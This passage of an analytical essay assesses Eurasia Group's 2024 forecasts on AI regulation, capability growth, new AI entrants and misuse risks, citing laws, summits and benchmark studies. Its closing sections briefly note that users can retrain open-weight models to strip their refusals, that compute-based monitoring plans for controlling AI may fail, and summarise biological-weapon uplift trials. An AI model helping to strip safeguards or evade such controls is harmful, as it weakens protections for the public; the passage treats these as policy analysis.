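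The forecast that there would be "no requirements" to assess a tool's effects on populations before release is harder to score, because two legislatures wrote such requirements into law in 2024. The EU put its version in Article 27 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for certain purposes such as credit scoring. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong. They must then send the results to a regulator. The duty does not fall on the company that builds the model, and it was due to apply only from August 2026.

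Colorado's law, signed in May 2024, required annual impact assessments for high-risk systems and was to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 the state postponed it to 30 June 2026, as National Law Review's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) reports, and then repealed it before that date. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the replacement, effective from January 2027, drops the annual assessments and the general duty of care but keeps transparency and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the American privacy group EPIC, describes the original as a prime target of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws.

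Neither duty applied to anyone in 2024, so the prediction was correct about the new AI laws. Taken literally, it was too strong even in January. EU data protection law already required an impact assessment before some risky uses of personal data, whether or not they involved AI, and under Article 27 the new assessment complements that one. China already required providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, although that assessment largely concerned political content. Bremmer and Kupchan were probably thinking of a broad duty on Western developers, which did not exist.

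### Attention did not fade

Of the causes Eurasia Group gave for AI governance falling behind, inertia has the least support. Eurasia Group expected most leaders to move on from AI to wars and the economy, but the available counts of government activity on AI rose. According to Stanford University's AI Index, US federal agencies issued 59 AI-related regulations in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and states passed 131 AI laws, up from 49. Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries rose by about a fifth. These measures are crude, since a narrow law on fake pornography counts as much as a broad one on safety testing, and a legislator who mentions AI may only want to promote it. Still, the increases are evidence against a loss of interest.

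South Korea and the United Kingdom also hosted a successor to the Bletchley summit in Seoul in May, six months after the first. Twenty-seven countries and the EU recognized there that governments have a significant role in setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, according to the AI Security Institute, but none of them adopted binding thresholds.

By the end of the year, governments' attention to AI had shifted toward growth and competition. In January 2025 Eurasia Group wrote that most governments were hesitant to regulate for fear of losing AI's economic benefits, that European policymakers were showing "buyer's remorse" over the AI Act, and that the next summit, in Paris, had become an "AI Action Summit" with a more growth-oriented mandate. The 2024 forecast did say that urgency would fade, particularly where governance demanded hard trade-offs. But Eurasia Group thought a major crisis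 could bring an inattentive government back to the subject, whereas a government focused on beating a rival might respond to the same crisis by speeding up.

### Broken pledges and missing signatures

The third cause was defection, which for Eurasia Group included both leaving non-binding agreements and never joining them. In Seoul, 16 companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company was to say what level of risk from its most advanced models would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and commit not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, so no company could miss the deadline in 2024. Most, but not all, of the 16 had published something by around the time of the summit.

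The White House commitments were older, dating from 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero.

Those zeros don't prove that anyone broke a promise, because a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how. There are also no earlier scores to compare them with. Defection means that companies cooperated and then stopped as the rewards for stopping grew, but a single low score is equally consistent with companies that never did much. The study is better evidence that the pledges were vague and poorly monitored than that signatories abandoned them in 2024.

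Refusing to sign is easier to observe. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the Seoul statement on risk thresholds. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. Their refusal is a good example of what Eurasia Group predicted, but it came a few weeks after the forecast year ended.

### Rules for election fakes

Regulators moved fastest where they could apply an existing law to AI. On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden robocall, the FCC ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial" voice covers voices cloned with AI, so callers need the recipient's consent to use them. The ruling took effect immediately and didn't need a vote in Congress.

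Laws restricting the content of deepfakes faced constitutional challenges in the US. About 20 states had rules on election deepfakes by the November vote, most of them requiring labels or banning deceptive fakes close to an election. California went furthest, partly in response to the parody video of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk shared. The man who made the video sued. In October 2024, about two weeks after Newsom signed one of the new laws, a federal judge blocked most of it because it probably violated the right to free speech. In August 2025 the same judge struck down that law and a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes.

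In *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy around the World*, a study for the democracy organization International IDEA, Calabrese and Müller note that the US Supreme Court treats content moderation as protected expression and that a 1996 law shields platforms from most liability for what users post. These protections made election fakes hard to regulate in the United States, however much attention legislators paid to the problem. Eurasia Group did not list these protections among the causes of AI governance falling behind.

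The EU had more legal power over platforms. Its Digital Services Act applied in full from February 2024 and requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. Calabrese and Müller credit it with pushing platforms to take some extra precautions before the European Parliament election, although authorities had hardly begun to enforce it. Enforcement also lagged in Romania's presidential election, as the European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok only after the first round.

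At the Munich Security Conference in February, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, also signed an accord to detect and counter deceptive AI election content. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, reviewed the accord a year later and found that signatories had reported various steps but that, without required reporting or independent checks, the public could not tell how well they had kept their commitments. The small number of damaging fakes in 2024 doesn't show whether they did, because demand and voters' limited attention would explain it even if the companies had done nothing.

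### What became of the measures

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. In August 2025, by contrast, the UN General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which Bremmer's advisory body had recommended. Eurasia Group had called such a panel useful but slow, and just creating it took a little over a year and a half from the forecast.

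The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The impact assessments in Article 27 also start on the earlier date. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from most of the rules unless their makers change the design significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The stated reasons for the postponement were delays in the technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that check compliance.

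The amendment also tightened some rules. It bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, and it lets the EU's AI Office fine companies for each day they refuse an inspection. The National Law Review cautions against reading the amendment as a broad pause in regulation.

Eurasia Group's forecast was about 2024, so these later reversals should not count in its favor. The executive order was fragile all along, since any president could revoke it and Trump had promised to, and a reader in December 2024 could fairly have counted that fragility against it. But the revocation itself depended on who won the election. The firm also made a separate forecast in January 2025 that the year would bring "the erosion of what few governance frameworks exist". The loss of the order counts toward that forecast, and crediting it to the earlier one as well would count it twice.

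### "Not enough"

Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2025*, published on 6 January 2025, moved AI from fourth place to eighth under the title "AI unbound". It acknowledged that notable initiatives had come to fruition in 2024, naming the EU, the Council of Europe and the United Nations, but argued that without strong and sustained support from governments and companies, these "will not be enough to keep pace with technological advances" (Eurasia Group, 2025).

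This claim is softer than the original. In January 2024 the firm said that regulatory efforts would "falter", but a year later it recalled having warned that they would "prove insufficient". Efforts that produced the world's broadest AI law did not obviously falter, but they can always be called insufficient, because the firm never said what would be enough. The phrase "will not be enough" is also about the future, so it is little evidence of whether the gap widened during 2024.

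It is reasonable to say, even without an exact threshold, that governance fell short for the most capable models, because Western governments had almost no binding control over them at the end of 2024. The claim that the gap grew is harder to support, since it requires comparing how fast AI and its governance moved, and the two are very different things. Bremmer and Kupchan could have avoided this problem by asking in advance whether, by the end of the year, any Western government would require an independent safety test before a leading model was released. No Western government did so.

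## Did AI advance and spread as the report expected?

AI improved quickly in 2024, fairly close to the pace Eurasia Group had forecast, as far as anyone can measure, though GPT-5 was not released that year. Strong models spread to more companies, but hardly any new countries reached the frontier, and there is little evidence that open-weight models helped anyone develop a weapon.

### A doubling of what?

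Doubling every six months means fourfold growth in a year, compared with about 1.6-fold under Bremmer's version of Moore's law, in which doubling takes 18 months. Many people put the Moore's law doubling at two years, which gives 1.4-fold growth a year and would mean AI doubles four times as fast rather than three times.

AI capability is much harder to measure than the number of transistors on a chip because it has no agreed unit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent and its successor GPT-4o scored 88.7 percent in 2024, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. No model can quadruple a score of 86 percent. By this measure, progress had nearly ended, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, which limits legitimate scores to around 93 percent.

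The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not use the reasoning methods introduced then. That is a clear acceleration, but the index has no natural zero, so a doubled score doesn't mean a model is twice as capable, just as 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C.

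### Where the figure probably came from

Bremmer and Kupchan gave no source for the six-month doubling. The closest match is in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). The paper estimated the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) of 123 milestone AI systems. It found that training compute doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every six months from 2010 to 2022, the same threefold ratio as in the forecast. It also noted that the slower trend roughly matched Moore's law.

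If this was the source, Eurasia Group turned a finding about AI's inputs into a claim about its outputs. Bremmer's own wording was loose. On the day the forecast appeared, he told an interviewer at TED that "every six months, you're getting a doubling capacity", according to a transcript in The Singju Post. A few months earlier, in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, he had written that the training compute of the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, which implies a doubling every 3.6 months.

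Bremmer (2025), in *AI will reshape politics globally*, credited the six-month doubling to Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who had described it at the company's Ignite conference in November 2024. That was ten months after the forecast, so Nadella's remarks can't be the original source. Nadella spoke of "performance", which is no better defined than "capability", and his company sells AI.

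The figure has held up well as a claim about compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Better chips explain only part of this, since the performance a dollar buys has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, roughly the pace of Moore's law. Companies also bought many more chips and ran them for longer. Sevilla and colleagues did find a slower doubling, about every ten months, for the largest models of 2015 to 2022, but they had fewer than 20 such models and thought the slowdown might be noise.

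### How long a task can a model finish?

The best test of the claim about capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times human experts on software tasks, runs each model several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50 percent. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works. It is meaningful to say that a time horizon has doubled because minutes have a natural zero.

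Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Eurasia Group's figure of fourfold annual growth, which means doubling every six months, is only a little high. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January 2026, it gave a more exact long-run doubling time of 196 days. The uncertainty range on the older tasks was 162 to 223 days, which includes six months.

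In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 alone, almost exactly what Eurasia Group had forecast, and about 135 days for 2025. METR's revised tasks give a much shorter doubling time of 89 days for models released since the start of 2024, compared with 109 days on the old tasks, but this period also includes 2025.

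| What grows | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capabilities", as Eurasia Group forecast | 2024 | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Transistors on a chip, by Bremmer's figure | Long-run | 18 months | 1.6-fold |
| Training compute of leading language models (Epoch AI) | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |
| Time horizon (Kwa and colleagues) | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time horizon, revised tasks (METR) | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
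| Time horizon, revised tasks (METR) | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Progress was less steady than the averages imply. On METR's revised estimates, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had one of only five or six minutes in May 2024, a rate of growth no faster than Moore's law. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reached an hour in February 2025, more than three doublings in nine months. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the time horizon doubled every 5.7 months on average, although each estimate has wide uncertainty and a different choice of models would give a different rate.

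The doublings of 2024 may also have been easier than later ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. He found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones, so a model needs much less improvement to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours. Much of the progress in 2024 fell within that easier range.

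METR's tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are tidier than most paid work, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected an error that had inflated the time horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. This matters less for 2024, because the error had less effect on earlier models. By November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

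### GPT-5 was late, but o1 was not

The GPT-5 forecast was wrong. Bremmer told Big Think in January 2024 that the model would come out "in the coming months" and make GPT-4 look like a child's toy. OpenAI released it in August 2025, more than seven months after the forecast year ended.

He was more accurate about the size of the improvement. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5 has a time horizon of 214 minutes, about 60 times GPT-4's. But other models had already made most of that gain by the time GPT-5 was released, and two weeks later Greenblatt wrote that progress in 2025 had involved no very large jumps. Eurasia Group also expected a new breakthrough to make GPT-5 obsolete within months. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had overtaken it with a time horizon of 320 minutes, though this continued the existing trend and was hardly an "inconceivable" breakthrough.

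The breakthrough of 2024 was OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It came out before GPT-5, with a preview in September and the full version in December.

This second stage of training was the most important advance of the year, and anyone who tracked pretraining alone would have missed it. Figures that Anthropic published two years later show how much the second stage contributed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his article, gives GPT-4o and o1 almost the same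 loss, about 0.904. Yet GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137.

OpenAI announced early results for o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. In a late note to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), its chair, Yoshua Bengio, wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had recently thought out of reach. He added that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how well it would do on more open-ended, real-world work.

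This supports the claim about speed, even though the forecast date for GPT-5 was wrong. OpenAI chose which model to call GPT-5, and if it had given o1 that name, the forecast would have come true with no change in the technology. The release date is therefore a poor test of how fast AI was improving, but Eurasia Group's forecast should still count as wrong.

### More companies, few new countries

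Open-weight models make advanced AI far easier to acquire than to develop, so the stricter test of Eurasia Group's forecast is which newcomers developed their own models.

France comes closest to being a newcomer. Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, released Mistral Large in February 2024 and reported a score of 81.2 percent on MMLU. Mistral Large 2 followed in July with 84 percent. Both models were strong but scored lower than GPT-4 had in March 2023. Mistral was not entirely new, since it had released well-regarded open-weight models before the forecast appeared.

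The Gulf states were further behind. In May 2024, Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 2, an 11-billion-parameter model that competed with American companies' small models. The institute had released the much larger Falcon 180B in September 2023, so state-backed language models already existed when Eurasia Group predicted them. The Emirates did more through partnerships with foreign companies. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, which agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud.

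The newcomer that came closest to the frontier was DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It released its V3 model with open weights on 26 December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out, and reported results comparable to GPT-4o's. It put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. R1, its answer to o1, followed on 20 January 2025, after the forecast year. DeepSeek fits the prediction about companies, but it isn't evidence for the prediction about countries, because Eurasia Group said China was one of the two countries that already dominated AI.

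There was also some progress on intelligence tools. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model for intelligence work. The model was well behind the best models of the time, and China was again not a newcomer.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, which makes it too expensive for most countries to compete for the lead. But better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, as Bremmer had argued in 2023. In December 2026, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had trained most of its recent frontier models with no more than 10^26 operations, and worried that plans to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters would therefore fail. That number is also the threshold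 above which Biden's executive order had required developers to report. Another commenter replied that the statement covers most of that year's Claude models, but the strongest could have used more.

### Did open models help anyone build a weapon?

Eurasia Group forecast that open models would "enhance the ability" of rogue actors, which could happen without any attack. No publicly known attack in 2024 involved a weapon that an open-weight model had helped create, so the case that the forecast came true depends on experiments.

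Two studies from January 2024 found that language models gave little help with biological attacks. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had teams role-play attackers planning to use a biological weapon. Teams with a language model did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet. OpenAI gave written tasks to 100 biology experts and students, half of whom had access to GPT-4. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Both studies were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

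A year later the evidence was less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report* found that new models could write better technical plans than experts with doctorates, though it was uncertain how much this would help a novice in practice. That finding relied largely on o1, a closed model, so it supports the general worry about AI and weapons more than the specific claim about open models.

Companies became more cautious in 2025. Anthropic in May and OpenAI in July each released a model under stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that it would help novices make biological weapons. Such safeguards work poorly for open-weight models, since users can retrain a model to remove its refusals and the developer cannot recall it. Before OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, it trained the model for harmful biological and hacking tasks as a test, and reported that it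 still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Outside tests would be more convincing, because OpenAI had an interest in releasing the model.

Good written answers also don't guarantee success in a laboratory. In a trial published in early 2026, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About 5 percent of those with access to leading AI models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. The novices with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual steps, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

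Bremmer's other example was malware, where open models have become a more serious concern. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. So if a company restricts access to a model because of its hacking abilities, anyone may be able to download a similar one only about half a year later.
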